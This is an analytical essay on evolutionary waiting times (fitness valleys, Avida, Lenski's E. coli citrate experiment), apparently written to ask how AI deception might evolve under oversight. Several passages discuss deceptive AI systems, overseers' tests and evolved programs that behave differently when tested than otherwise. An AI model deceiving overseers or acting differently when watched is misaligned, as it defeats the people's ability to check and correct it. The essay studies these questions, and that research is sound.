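The selection differential, $S$, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the offspring. The response, $R$, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a flock averages 800 grams, the chosen parents average 900 and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average 830 grams. $S$ equals the covariance term in the Price equation, and $h^2$ accounts for the part of the parents' advantage that isn't passed on.

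The equation covers one generation. Applying it to many generations assumes that heritability and variation stay about the same, which requires new mutations to replace the variation that selection uses up.

The best-known calculation of this kind is Nilsson and Pelger's *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). Their model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms as the protein in it becomes denser. Each change lets the eye pick up more spatial detail, so selection for sharper vision favours it.

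They measured the whole route in steps of 1%, such as lengthening some part by 1% or raising the density of a protein by 1%. The route took 1,829 steps, which multiply to a total change of $1.01^{1829}$, or about 80 million times. This is equivalent to stretching a single length by that factor.

The breeder's equation then gives the speed. Nilsson and Pelger wrote the selection differential as $S = iVm$, where $m$ is the average of the trait, $V$ is its standard deviation as a fraction of that average, and $i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the parents exceed the average. They chose a heritability of 0.5 and set both $i$ and $V$ at 0.01, which are deliberately low values. The response is

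$$R = 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times m = 0.00005\,m$$

or 0.005% per generation. At this pace a step of 1% takes 199 generations, and the number for the whole eye is

$$n = \frac{1829 \times \ln 1.01}{\ln 1.00005} \approx 364{,}000$$

With one generation a year, a camera-type eye would take less than 400,000 years.

"Pessimistic" is a fair description of the speed, since the heavy line of Virginia chickens gained about 1.6% per generation for 40 generations, more than 300 times as fast. If breeders selected for sharp vision as strictly as the Russian researchers selected for tameness, keeping the best 10%, $i$ would be about 1.75 and the calculation would give about 2,100 generations. This is probably too low, because such strict selection could use up variation faster than mutation supplied it. Even so, estimates for the same series of steps can range from about 2,100 generations to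 364,000, depending on the strength of selection.

The model's assumptions about the route are more generous. Nilsson and Pelger laid out a sequence of changes that each improve the image, so no eye ever gets stuck partway, and calculated how long a population would take to complete it. They also started with light-sensitive cells already in place. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* corrects the common description of the model as a simulation, since nothing in it mutates or reproduces.

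*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool that lets anyone rerun the calculation with other values. Its makers' preliminary analyses support the original result, but they warn that the calculation covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. An animal also needs nerves and a brain that can use the image. This omission is important for goal-directed traits, which depend on how a system uses information as well as whether it receives it. To do the same calculation for deception, one would need a list of intermediate behaviours, each of them rewarded, and a measure of the distance between them.

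### Waiting for parts that earn nothing alone

Some combinations offer no such path. Two mutations may be useful together even though the first has no effect, or does harm, without the second. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape, and say that the population has to cross a plateau if the first mutation has no effect, or a fitness valley if it does harm.

The wait for a single useful mutation is the simplest case. In a population of $N$ individuals, each with a chance $\mu$ of acquiring the mutation per generation, $N\mu$ new carriers arise per generation. Only a fraction $s$ of them get past the early generations in which bad luck can wipe them out, so the expected wait is

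$$\frac{1}{N\mu s}$$

In a population of 100,000 individuals, with a mutation rate of one in a million and an advantage of 10%, the expected wait for a beneficial mutation that survives and spreads is 100 generations. The mutation then needs about another hundred generations to take over the population.

Now suppose that the 10% advantage requires two mutations, each with the same rate. If the first mutation is harmless, it can persist for a long time, so the second can occur many generations later. Multiplying by $\mu$ again gives 100 million generations, which is far too high because it assumes that both mutations must occur in one individual in the same generation.

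Weissman and colleagues explain how this works for asexual organisms, where each individual copies one parent. A harmless mutation spreads or dies out purely by chance. Most new lineages die within a few generations, but about one in $T$ survives for $T$ generations, and by then it has about $T$ members. That makes roughly $T \times T$ opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity has a chance of $\mu s$ of producing a double carrier whose descendants survive, so a lineage is likely to succeed once $T^2$ reaches $1/(\mu s)$. In the example, $T$ is about 3,200. One lineage in about 3,200 gets that far, a new lineage arises every ten generations, and the expected wait is about 32,000 generations. As a formula it is

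$$\frac{1}{N\mu\sqrt{\mu s}}$$

If the first mutation reduces fitness by a fraction $\delta$, its lineages rarely outlive $1/\delta$ generations, and the wait becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{N\mu^2 s}$$

once $\delta$ is well above $2\sqrt{\mu s}$. A cost of only 1% raises the wait in the example from 32,000 generations to a million.

These two formulas apply to populations of intermediate size. In a small population, a harmless first mutation can take over by luck before the second arises. Each new carrier's lineage has a $1/N$ chance of doing so, and $N\mu$ new carriers arise per generation, so population size cancels out and the wait for this first takeover is $1/\mu$. In a very large population, carriers of the first mutation constantly arise and accumulate, and if that mutation is harmless, the wait for both mutations is inversely proportional to the square root of population size. The table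 below applies Weissman and colleagues' formulas to three population sizes, with mutation rates of one in a million and a final advantage of 10%.

| Population | One useful mutation | Two, the first harmless | Two, the first costing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 generations | 1 million | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 100 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | less than 1 | 400 | 1,000 |

Weissman and colleagues checked their theory against computer simulations, with 500 runs for each setting. The theory's predictions matched the simulations well, except near the point where one new carrier arises per generation, where they were off by up to about 30%.

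Requiring a third part makes the difference between harmless and harmful steps much larger. If both intermediate stages are harmless and the population is large enough, the wait grows by a factor of $(s/\mu)^{1/4}$, or about 18 with these numbers. If each stage reduces fitness by 1%, the wait grows by a factor of $\delta/\mu$, or 10,000. The same pattern appears in *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), where the rate of crossing a valley is proportional to population size times the mutation rate raised to the power of the valley's length.

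An intermediate step can also bring an advantage too small to matter. Weissman and colleagues show that an advantage smaller than about $\sqrt{\mu s}$ has almost no effect on how the first mutation spreads before the second arrives. In the example this threshold is 0.03%, so a first mutation with an advantage of 0.01% would save hardly any time, while one with an advantage of 1% would save a great deal. A step therefore counts as rewarded only if its advantage is large enough for the population and mutation rate.

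All these waits are averages, and the timing of a valley crossing is close to random. If the expected wait is a million generations, there is still a 1% chance that the crossing happens in the first 10,000. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) describes crossings as very rare but fast, so an observer would probably see a long period without change and then a new trait spreading within a few dozen or a few hundred generations. If deception were a trait of this kind, its absence over many rounds would therefore be little evidence of how soon it would appear.

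### What shortens the wait

The model includes only one route to one useful combination, with mutations in a fixed order, but most traits probably have several routes. Weissman and colleagues show that the rates of separate routes add up. If any of a hundred unrelated pairs of mutations would produce the trait, and each pair has an expected wait of a million generations, the first should arrive after about 10,000. There may be many more ways to mislead an overseer than to build a particular protein, so an estimate based on one mechanism could be much too long.

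Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, find that a little recombination may cut the wait for a useful pair of mutations by several orders of magnitude, because it can bring together mutations from different parents. Too much recombination lengthens the wait, because it breaks up the pair as soon as it forms. The effect reverses when the recombination rate is about equal to the selective advantage of the pair.

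Splitting a population into groups can also help it cross a fitness valley faster. In a small group, a slightly harmful first mutation sometimes spreads to every member by chance, and the second mutation can then arise in any of them. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, calculated when this speeds up crossing for a whole population whose groups are connected by migration. The groups have to be small enough for the harmful mutation to take over by chance. In the best case, the population crosses the valley as fast as its fastest group.

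A mutation that is harmful on average may still spread while a changing environment temporarily favours it. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* therefore deals mainly with "strict" valleys, in which no intermediate is ever favoured. It then allows one intermediate a single favourable phase, the "pit stop" of its subtitle. AI systems face changing tests and markets, so a disposition that lowers a system's score on one benchmark may raise it on the next.

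### When length makes the wait hopeless

The wait for a trait can be long if it needs two or three unrewarded parts, and longer than the history of life if it needs hundreds. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how the wait grows with the length $L$ of the genetic sequence that evolution has to find. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches any given target at about a quarter of its positions. They counted a search as successful when the sequence differed from an ideal one in no more than a fraction $c$ of positions. Outside that range the fitness landscape was flat, meaning that no sequence was better than any other.

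The result is a sharp threshold at $c = 3/4$. A drifting sequence tends towards the random level, where three quarters of its letters are wrong. If a sequence with that many errors is good enough, the expected time to reach the target grows only as a power of $L$. If it isn't, drift carries the sequence away from the target as often as it brings it close, and the expected time grows exponentially. In their supplementary calculations, Chatterjee and colleagues find that a sequence of 100 letters takes 74 million steps to match the target at half its positions. A sequence of 1,000 letters, about the length of a bacterial gene, takes about $10^{65}$ steps. Bacteria have had at most about $10^{14}$ generations since life began.

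*Scaling properties of evolutionary paths in a biophysical model of protein adaptation* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about evolution without selection. On average, a population has to explore the entire space of sequences before it first finds a particular one, and that space grows exponentially with sequence length.

Parallel searches don't solve the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues find that if $10^{24}$ independent populations searched for the 1,000-letter target, the chance of any of them succeeding within $10^{14}$ generations would be below $10^{-26}$. A reward that begins near the target doesn't solve it either. If fitness starts to rise only once half the letters are right, a population still has to reach that point by chance, which takes the same $10^{65}$ steps.

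The paper describes a "regeneration process" that avoids the exponentially long wait. Suppose some mechanism, such as accidental gene duplication, keeps producing new starting sequences that are only $k$ mutations from the target. Most drift away, but each has at least a $1/(4L)^k$ chance of going straight to the target, where $L$ is the sequence length. For two mutations and 1,000 letters, that is one in 16 million. The number of attempts needed then grows as a power of $L$, about $L^{k+1}$, instead of exponentially. The mechanism must keep producing new starting sequences, because a single attempt that starts two mutations away still has an exponentially long expected wait.

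This also explains why Weissman and colleagues get such moderate numbers. In their model, most of the population stays at its starting point, a few steps from the goal, because mutations off the route are harmful. New lineages therefore keep starting afresh from that point.

The biologist Claus Wilke, in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), accepts the mathematics but objects that the exponential result follows from assuming a flat landscape. On a perfectly smooth landscape, search time grows only with the logarithm of sequence length. In the most favourable version, selection keeps every correct letter and every wrong letter is redrawn at random each round, so a sequence of 1,000 letters would be complete in about 25 rounds. Wilke also calls the regeneration process close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution finds things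 that are near enough to find.

He is right that it takes evidence to tell which landscape is realistic, and he cites the Avida experiment and citrate-eating *E. coli* as evidence against exponential waits. Those cases show that evolution can find some complex functions in a reasonable time, but not that every function has a route evolution can follow. When there is no such route, the mathematics of Chatterjee and colleagues is still a good guide to what happens.

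### The quantities that set the number

No single number of generations can settle the dispute between Boudry and his critics, because the calculation needs different inputs for different kinds of trait. For a trait that already exists, it needs the trait's starting share of the population, its advantage and how faithfully it is copied. For a trait that develops through rewarded steps, it needs how far the trait must develop, the strength of selection, heritability and the supply of new variation. For a trait whose parts are not rewarded until they are combined, population size and mutation rate become important, along with the number of parts, the disadvantage of having only some of them, and the number of different combinations that would work.

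The mutation rate affects the wait for a two-part trait more than the population size does. Multiplying the population by ten cuts the wait by a factor of ten at most, over the range where the intermediate formulas hold. Multiplying the mutation rate by ten cuts it by a factor of about 32 if the first part is harmless, and by 100 if it is harmful. AI systems could differ greatly from bacteria in these quantities. Suppose a population has only 100 AI variants, each with a one in a thousand chance per generation of acquiring either part of a two-part trait that gives a 10% advantage. If the first part is harmless, the expected wait is about 1,100 generations. If a single edit supplied both parts at that same rate, the expected wait would be 100 generations.

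The number of consecutive parts that bring no reward has the largest effect on the number of generations, and it is also the hardest factor to measure. It depends on what the parts do before the trait is complete, and a researcher who looks only at the finished trait can easily miss that a part once had another use.

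## Whether complex traits need useful intermediate steps

Biologists can rarely find out what the parts of a trait did before the trait was complete, because most intermediate forms died out without leaving a record. But in Avida, the software world in which programs evolved the logic function EQU, researchers can trace a program's complete ancestry back to the start of a run. They can also choose which intermediate steps to reward, and rerun evolution with some of those rewards removed.

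### The digital organisms

An organism in Avida is a circular list of instructions with its own simulated processor, which holds 32-bit strings in three registers and two stacks. Most of the 26 possible instructions copy the program, move strings around, or handle input and output. Only one, nand, performs logic. It compares two strings position by position and gives a 0 where both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else.

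Lenski and colleagues wrote the first organism by hand. Of its 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. They filled a grid of 3,600 places with identical copies of it. When an organism divided, its offspring landed at random in the parent's place or one of the eight around it, and the previous occupant died.

When a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each offspring had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A program of 50 instructions therefore had 0.225 mutations per copy on average, and about four in five copies had no mutations.

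The organisms are programs that compete for processing time, since a program that runs faster copies itself sooner. Each organism gets a basic share in proportion to its length, and it can multiply that share by performing any of nine logic functions on strings it reads from its environment. All 32 bits of the answer have to be right, and each function can multiply the share only once in an organism's lifetime.

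| Function | Minimum number of nand operations | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions runs about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

EQU is the hardest because it takes at least five nand operations, and the program has to store and retrieve the intermediate results in the right order. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself. Even the simplest functions were more than one mutation away from the ancestor.

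Each run lasted 100,000 updates, where an update is the time in which organisms execute an average of 30 instructions each. The ancestor needed 189 instructions to produce an offspring, so a run lasted $100{,}000 \times 30 / 189 = 15{,}873$ generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. The actual number of generations varied because later organisms took more or less time to reproduce.

### Taking the rewards away

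With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved EQU. The team then tested all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, running ten populations under each. EQU evolved at least once under every arrangement, so no single function or pair of functions was indispensable. Overall, 124 of these 360 populations (34%) evolved EQU, and the difference from 46% could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

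In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, and none of them evolved it. These populations tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that could receive every reward, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Together they tested more than a billion genotypes, a minute fraction of the about $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible programs of 50 instructions.

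Rewarding simpler functions made a very large difference, but zero successes in 50 runs doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without those rewards. If each run had a 5% chance of success, all fifty would still fail about one time in thirteen. Genome length may explain some of the difference, because genomes usually grew before EQU appeared, and the populations that could earn only the EQU reward tended to have short ones.

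Lenski and colleagues also tried removing one, two or all eight of the simpler rewards, but not three to seven, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in that range. The best clue comes from the 23 populations that evolved EQU, where the parent of the first organism to perform EQU already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven.

Lenski and colleagues chose a complex function that could be built from simpler functions that were also useful. They raise the objection that this "stacked the deck" and reply that evolutionary theory requires it, since Darwin claimed that complex organs evolve where the intermediate stages are useful. Their experiment tested that claim by making the simpler functions useless.

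The reply seems right as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't show how often complex traits outside Avida have useful intermediate steps. The team knew in advance that the simpler functions could serve as building blocks for EQU, because every function in the table can be built from nand. Nobody has a comparable table for deception. AI developers reward many simpler abilities, but we need separate evidence to show which of them are parts of a strategic trait.

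### One lineage, step by step

In one of the 23 successful populations, Lenski and colleagues took the most common genotype at the end of the run and traced its ancestors back to the hand-written program. EQU first appeared at step 111 of this lineage.

A step is a generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent, so the count of steps leaves out every generation in which copying was perfect. EQU appeared at update 27,450, about 4,400 ancestral generations into the run, so reading "111 steps" as 111 generations would underestimate the number of generations by a factor of about 40.

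Counting steps also leaves out most of the failures. At 0.225 mutations per copy, a lineage of 4,400 generations would collect about a thousand mutations if mutations didn't affect survival. This lineage had collected 121 by the time it evolved EQU (some steps contained two or three). Most organisms with new mutations left no lasting descendants, so they don't appear when a successful lineage is traced back.

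Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the 45 improvements produced a logic function the parent didn't have, and six of those 13 also eliminated a simpler function.

The mutation just before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that completed EQU. When the team reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost that function, so the mutation had been necessary.

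The other populations took very different routes. EQU first appeared between step 51 and step 721, though in principle 16 mutations would have been enough. A single mutation completed the function in 19 of the 23 populations, and a double mutation completed it in the other four. Twenty of these final changes would have been harmful if EQU had brought no reward, usually because they broke something else. In five populations the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on that harmful step.

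### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

*Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity* (Barton and Zuidema, 2003), a commentary on the experiment, argues that these harmful steps are less surprising than they look. In a population of only 3,600, some harmful mutations spread by chance. Avida's organisms also reproduce asexually, so a harmful mutation can spread with a useful one in the same genome, and two mutations that help only in combination stay together.

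Barton and Zuidema also estimate how often such pairs arise, using the same reasoning as the formula for crossing a fitness valley. In Avida, a particular substitution at a particular site happens about once in 10,000 copies. If the first mutation halves fitness, any given pair should appear about once every 14,000 generations in a population of 3,600, or roughly once per run. If the mutation rate were a hundred times lower, the wait would be ten thousand times as long. They conclude that such pairs would be unlikely in most real organisms, where mutation rates at each site are low. They mention exceptions, such as some RNA molecules in which one base changes by chance and its partner changes soon afterwards, restoring the bond between them.

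*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested what harmful mutations contribute to evolution by preventing them in some populations. Those populations ended up with significantly lower fitness than populations that could have harmful mutations.

Blocking harmful mutations has side effects, as Covert (2010) explains in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, the dissertation behind the study. The software test-ran each mutant before letting it into the population. If the mutation was harmful, the software could undo it, which lowers the total mutation rate, or replace it with a new random mutation, which makes a larger share of mutations lethal. Covert tried five variants to account for these side effects, each with 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms for about 45,000 generations.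 All five finished with lower median fitness than the control populations. But in every variant at least one population matched the highest fitness in the controls, so populations could reach that level without harmful steps, though they did so less often.

Very few harmful mutations helped populations evolve further. In a blog post about the work, Covert counts 36 across 50 populations that became beneficial and made further improvements possible, only 11 of which were necessary for the population's continued evolution. In one case analysed in the dissertation, the harmful mutation replaced an earlier change that had made copying slightly faster but had also made EQU very hard, if not impossible, to reach.

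Covert, Lenski and colleagues also found that substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or removed the long-term benefit of harmful mutations, but allowing sexual recombination did not.

*From Bad to Good* reports a similar result outside Avida, in simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules that evolved towards a target shape. Nearly a third of the mutations in the successful lineages were harmful when they arose, and later mutations made more than half of these neutral or beneficial. These molecules were also asexual. Their fitness rose with their similarity to the target, so many of the steps around the harmful ones were rewarded.

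### Parasites instead of bigger rewards

Lenski's team gave larger rewards for harder functions. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed this incentive and added parasites. The organisms in their version of Avida, called hosts, had to perform at least one of the nine functions to obtain resources, but a hard function brought no more resources than an easy one. Parasites were other programs that could infect a host if they had a function in common with it, and an infecting parasite took 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts and parasites could at first perform only NOT.

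After 500,000 updates, or about 7,900 generations of the ancestral host, EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The hosts without parasites still became a little more complex, because they couldn't survive with anything simpler than NOT, so random change could only make them more complex.

A host under attack can escape parasites by switching from NOT to another function, but it's less clear why this should lead all the way to EQU. A complex function gives no general protection in this system, because any parasite that performs it can infect the host. Hosts and parasites could have kept switching back and forth between two easy functions forever.

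Zaman and colleagues found that the parasites prevented this by keeping their old functions. A typical host performed one function, but parasites often performed four or five, including some that few hosts still used. Going back to an old function therefore gave a host little protection, so it had to find a new, usually harder one. In a version with only one host and one parasite at each stage, the parasites no longer benefited from the range of functions they had accumulated, and the hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

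To have their full effect, the parasites also had to keep evolving in response to the hosts. In one test, the team took the mix of parasites from halfway through a run and kept it fixed. In another, they replayed the changes in the parasite population from an earlier run, so the parasites changed over time but didn't respond to the hosts. In both tests, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than they did when they coevolved with parasites.

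This is consistent with the 2003 result, because the intermediate steps were still useful. Each new function gave the host an immediate advantage by helping it escape. But nobody had to draw up a list of rewards that led towards EQU.

Coevolution also changed how quickly the hosts could evolve their next function. Mutations that switch a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. A generation count based on a fixed supply of useful mutations would leave out this effect.

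Overseers who test AI systems for deception might create a similar pressure. If they keep their old tests and add new ones, a deceptive system can survive only by deceiving in a new way. But the comparison is loose, because a host had to perform some function that a parasite could exploit, while an AI system can also pass the tests by being honest.

### When a better score isn't progress

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) found that giving partial credit did not help complex traits evolve.

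Their system starts from random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. Unlike Avida, it has no hand-written ancestor, so the programs first have to evolve the ability to copy themselves. Programs that pass a test, calculating a given polynomial, are more likely to interact with another program and so to overwrite it with a copy of themselves.

When the team devoted a whole population of 524,288 programs to a single polynomial, evolution solved at most the 15 simplest of the 32 tasks. Rewarding programs for getting closer to the right answer, instead of grading them pass or fail, made no significant difference. Evolution worked much better when the team divided the same number of programs into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial, and let 5% of pairings draw a partner from the whole population. Solutions to easy polynomials then spread to other groups and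 became starting points for solving harder ones, including quadratics and cubics.

The useful intermediate steps weren't always the obvious ones. The team tried giving the entire population one task after another, from easier to harder. The population did markedly better on quadratics and cubics when the sequence followed the ancestry of solutions from the earlier runs. Partial credit helps only if it rewards something that later steps can build on, because a program whose output is numerically close to the right answer may still be many mutations away from a program that works.

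When the team penalised long calculations during the test in these runs, a few populations unexpectedly evolved programs that stopped early when tested but not when copying themselves. The programs used as their cue a register that nearly always held a non-zero value during the test and always held zero otherwise.

Barton and Zuidema complained in 2003 that digital evolution made too little use of population genetics, and asked whether one could predict how long a function like EQU would take to evolve. Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026), in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, do this for a much simpler system. They evolved networks of NAND gates by rewiring one connection at a time. A network's fitness was the share of the four possible input pairs for which it gave the right output. The networks started out computing NAND, which is wrong for all four pairs, and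 had to evolve to compute AND.

The number of possible networks explodes as gates are added, but the number of mutations needed grew only in proportion to the number of gates, from about 90 with 10 gates to about 7,400 with 1,000. The initial networks had just three connections that affected the output, whatever their size, so in a large network nearly every mutation hit wiring that did nothing. When Farheen and colleagues started instead from networks in which every connection mattered, a few dozen mutations were enough at almost any size. What counted was the fraction of possible mutations that improved fitness. (Larger networks also mutate more often, so even in the first case the time in generations hardly changed.)

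This result suggests that evolution can work in vast search spaces. But the networks never needed more than four improvements, and Farheen and colleagues warn that their calculation may fail where no single mutation helps. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU were in that situation.

A population can get closer to evolving a new trait without its scores showing it. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) restarted evolution many times from successive points in a run's history and counted how often it succeeded. Their programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations solved the problem within 200 generations, and they replayed each of those three 100 times from every generation up to the solution.

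In the first population, the best score rose to 75% at generation 28 and was still 75% at generation 39, when the chance of eventually solving the problem jumped from 1% to 40%. In another population, the score climbed well past 75% but the chance of success did not rise. Ferguson and Lalejini also cite a replay study in Avida in which a single harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving a simple form of learning by 64 percentage points, 26 steps before the learning appeared.

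Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection could build deception gradually, because designers would have to fail to respond to it at every stage. But a designer watching the best score in Ferguson and Lalejini's first population would have seen nothing to respond to at generation 39.

### What carries over from Avida

Lenski told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that agreement between digital and bacterial experiments "suggests some generality", and that a disagreement would be a reason to look for the cause. The dependence on useful intermediate steps and the advantage of having many possible routes probably both generalise, because they follow from the mathematics of waiting times and don't rely on anything peculiar to Avida's instructions.

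The number of generations in Avida doesn't carry over to other systems, because it depends on Avida's high mutation rate and its rewards, which are enormous by biological standards. Nelson and Sanford (2011) tested smaller rewards in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. With rewards that raised fitness by about 7.5% or less, no new functions evolved, and the organisms lost those they already had. With rewards of about 20%, only half the functions evolved.

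Copying errors can explain much of this. At the mutation rate of the 2003 experiment, about 8% of copies would have a substitution in at least one of the 35 instructions that EQU required, so EQU would need an advantage of about 9% to persist. Nelson and Sanford's result is a good reason not to assume that any reward, however small, is enough. But the threshold applies to a system that makes copying errors. A developer who duplicates an AI model's parameters gets an exact copy, so a much smaller advantage could preserve a trait, at least until further training changed the model.

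In Avida, selecting against a trait does not always remove it. EQU and the simpler function AND often share instructions. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports that when 100 populations evolved with a reward for EQU and a penalty for AND, only 47 lost AND. In five other cases in the study, every population lost the penalised function. If deception shares parts with abilities that developers reward, such as keeping track of what a reader knows, penalising deception may likewise remove it from only some lineages.

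## How long bacteria, viruses and yeast took to evolve new abilities

Living microbes start with a long evolutionary history, unlike the hand-written ancestor in Avida. *E. coli* has thousands of genes, many of which it uses only in certain conditions, so a population can sometimes gain a new ability by using an old gene in a new way. The time this takes depends heavily on how the experimenter treats the microbes and can vary widely, as one dispute about *E. coli* shows.

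### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from a single clone of *E. coli*. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into a new flask of fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold before their food runs out. This takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64, doublings, so the populations go through about 6.64 generations a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. They can thaw a sample years later to compare it with its descendants or let it evolve again.

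Lenski first called this a long-term experiment after about ten months, when it reached 2,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). The biologist Jeffrey Barrick took it over in 2022 and ran it in Texas for three years. Barrick reports in *Return of the coli* (2025) that it restarted in Michigan at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, and that his team froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. If the daily transfers have continued without a break, the experiment is now at about 85,000 generations.

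Most of the evolved changes improved something the bacteria could already do. The cells became larger, and they now start growing as soon as they reach fresh medium, whereas the ancestor took about an hour. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* cites an analysis in which fitness kept rising for 50,000 generations without reaching a maximum.

The flasks also contain citrate, a second food that the ancestor couldn't eat, with 12 molecules of it for every molecule of glucose. Citrate helps the cells take up iron, but they need less than a hundredth of this amount for that. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the excess to a 1950 recipe that later laboratories kept. The extra citrate had made penicillin deadlier in an unrelated procedure.

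*E. coli* can normally use citrate only when there is no oxygen, and microbiologists partly define the species by this limitation. In one of the twelve populations, cells that could use citrate with oxygen present had appeared by generation 31,500. By generation 33,000, their descendants made up most of the population, which had grown several times larger.

### How one population came to use citrate

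*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, by Blount, Barrick and colleagues, divides the evolution of a new trait into three stages. During potentiation, mutations accumulate that make the trait possible. The trait first appears, in a weak form, during actualization, and it becomes effective during refinement.

Actualization changed when the cell uses an existing gene. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter protein that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for succinate, a smaller molecule. Normally the cell uses this gene only without oxygen. In the successful lineage, a copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters and placed the second copy right next to the first. This put one copy of *citT* behind a different promoter, a stretch of DNA where the cell begins to read a gene. The new promoter works when oxygen is present,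 so the cell could make the same transporter in those conditions too.

Blount and his colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They put the new promoter in front of *citT* in a cell that couldn't use citrate, taken from the same population, and the cell became able to use citrate weakly. They also collected 13 descendants of a citrate-using cell after those descendants had lost the ability, and found that all 13 had lost the duplication.

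The first version of the ability to grow on citrate helped very little. The engineered cells took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, but cells in the long-term experiment are transferred every day. The engineered cells still had a 1.0% advantage over otherwise identical cells.

During refinement, the lineage acquired more copies of the rearranged segment. When the team gave a cell many copies at once, it grew on citrate about as well as a cell from generation 33,000. Another mutation switched on *dctA*, a gene for a transporter that brings succinate back into the cell. Leon and colleagues call this mutation critical because *citT* can bring in citrate only while the cell has something to send out.

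To study potentiation, Blount thawed cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared 17 times among 270 starting clones, always in clones from generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor never produced it, although the Harvard Gazette reports that 10 trillion cells from early generations were tested.

By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches, which coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. Of the clones tested, 8 of 37 from the branch that eventually evolved citrate use could evolve it again, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two branches combined. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations had made the trait more likely, one before the branches separated and one in the branch that evolved it.

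In the replays, the bacteria also took the last step to using citrate through different mutations. Among 19 new citrate users, eight had duplications similar to the original, though no two had the same boundaries. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA had landed in front of *citT*, bringing a promoter with it. All 19 had mutations affecting *citT*, a gene the bacteria already had.

### A first step that changed its value

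If the last step was so easy to take, why did it need 30,000 generations of preparation? Leon and colleagues investigated this by giving the first step to cells that had lived much earlier. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and 24 later strains, and competed each against the same strain without it. Grouping related strains along the successful lineage gave these results:

| Strains | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
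|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early descendants | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step was probably already slightly useful on the first day. It couldn't spread then because mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more useful, and cells carrying them would have displaced any early citrate user. By generation 10,000 the lineage had acquired mutations that made active *citT* harmful. Later mutations removed the harm, and by then the lineage had already made most of the easy improvements on glucose, so an advantage of 2.4% was among the best still available.

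Leon and colleagues suggest that a mutation in the gene *nadR*, which arose in all twelve populations, may have made active *citT* harmful, and that mutations in *arcB* and *gltA* may have reversed this. The evidence is strongest for *gltA*. When Barrick's group removed that mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the duplication became highly harmful. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that the mutation helped cells grow on acetate, which *E. coli* releases as it consumes glucose. The mutation was therefore beneficial before citrate use evolved, much as the simpler logic functions were before EQU.

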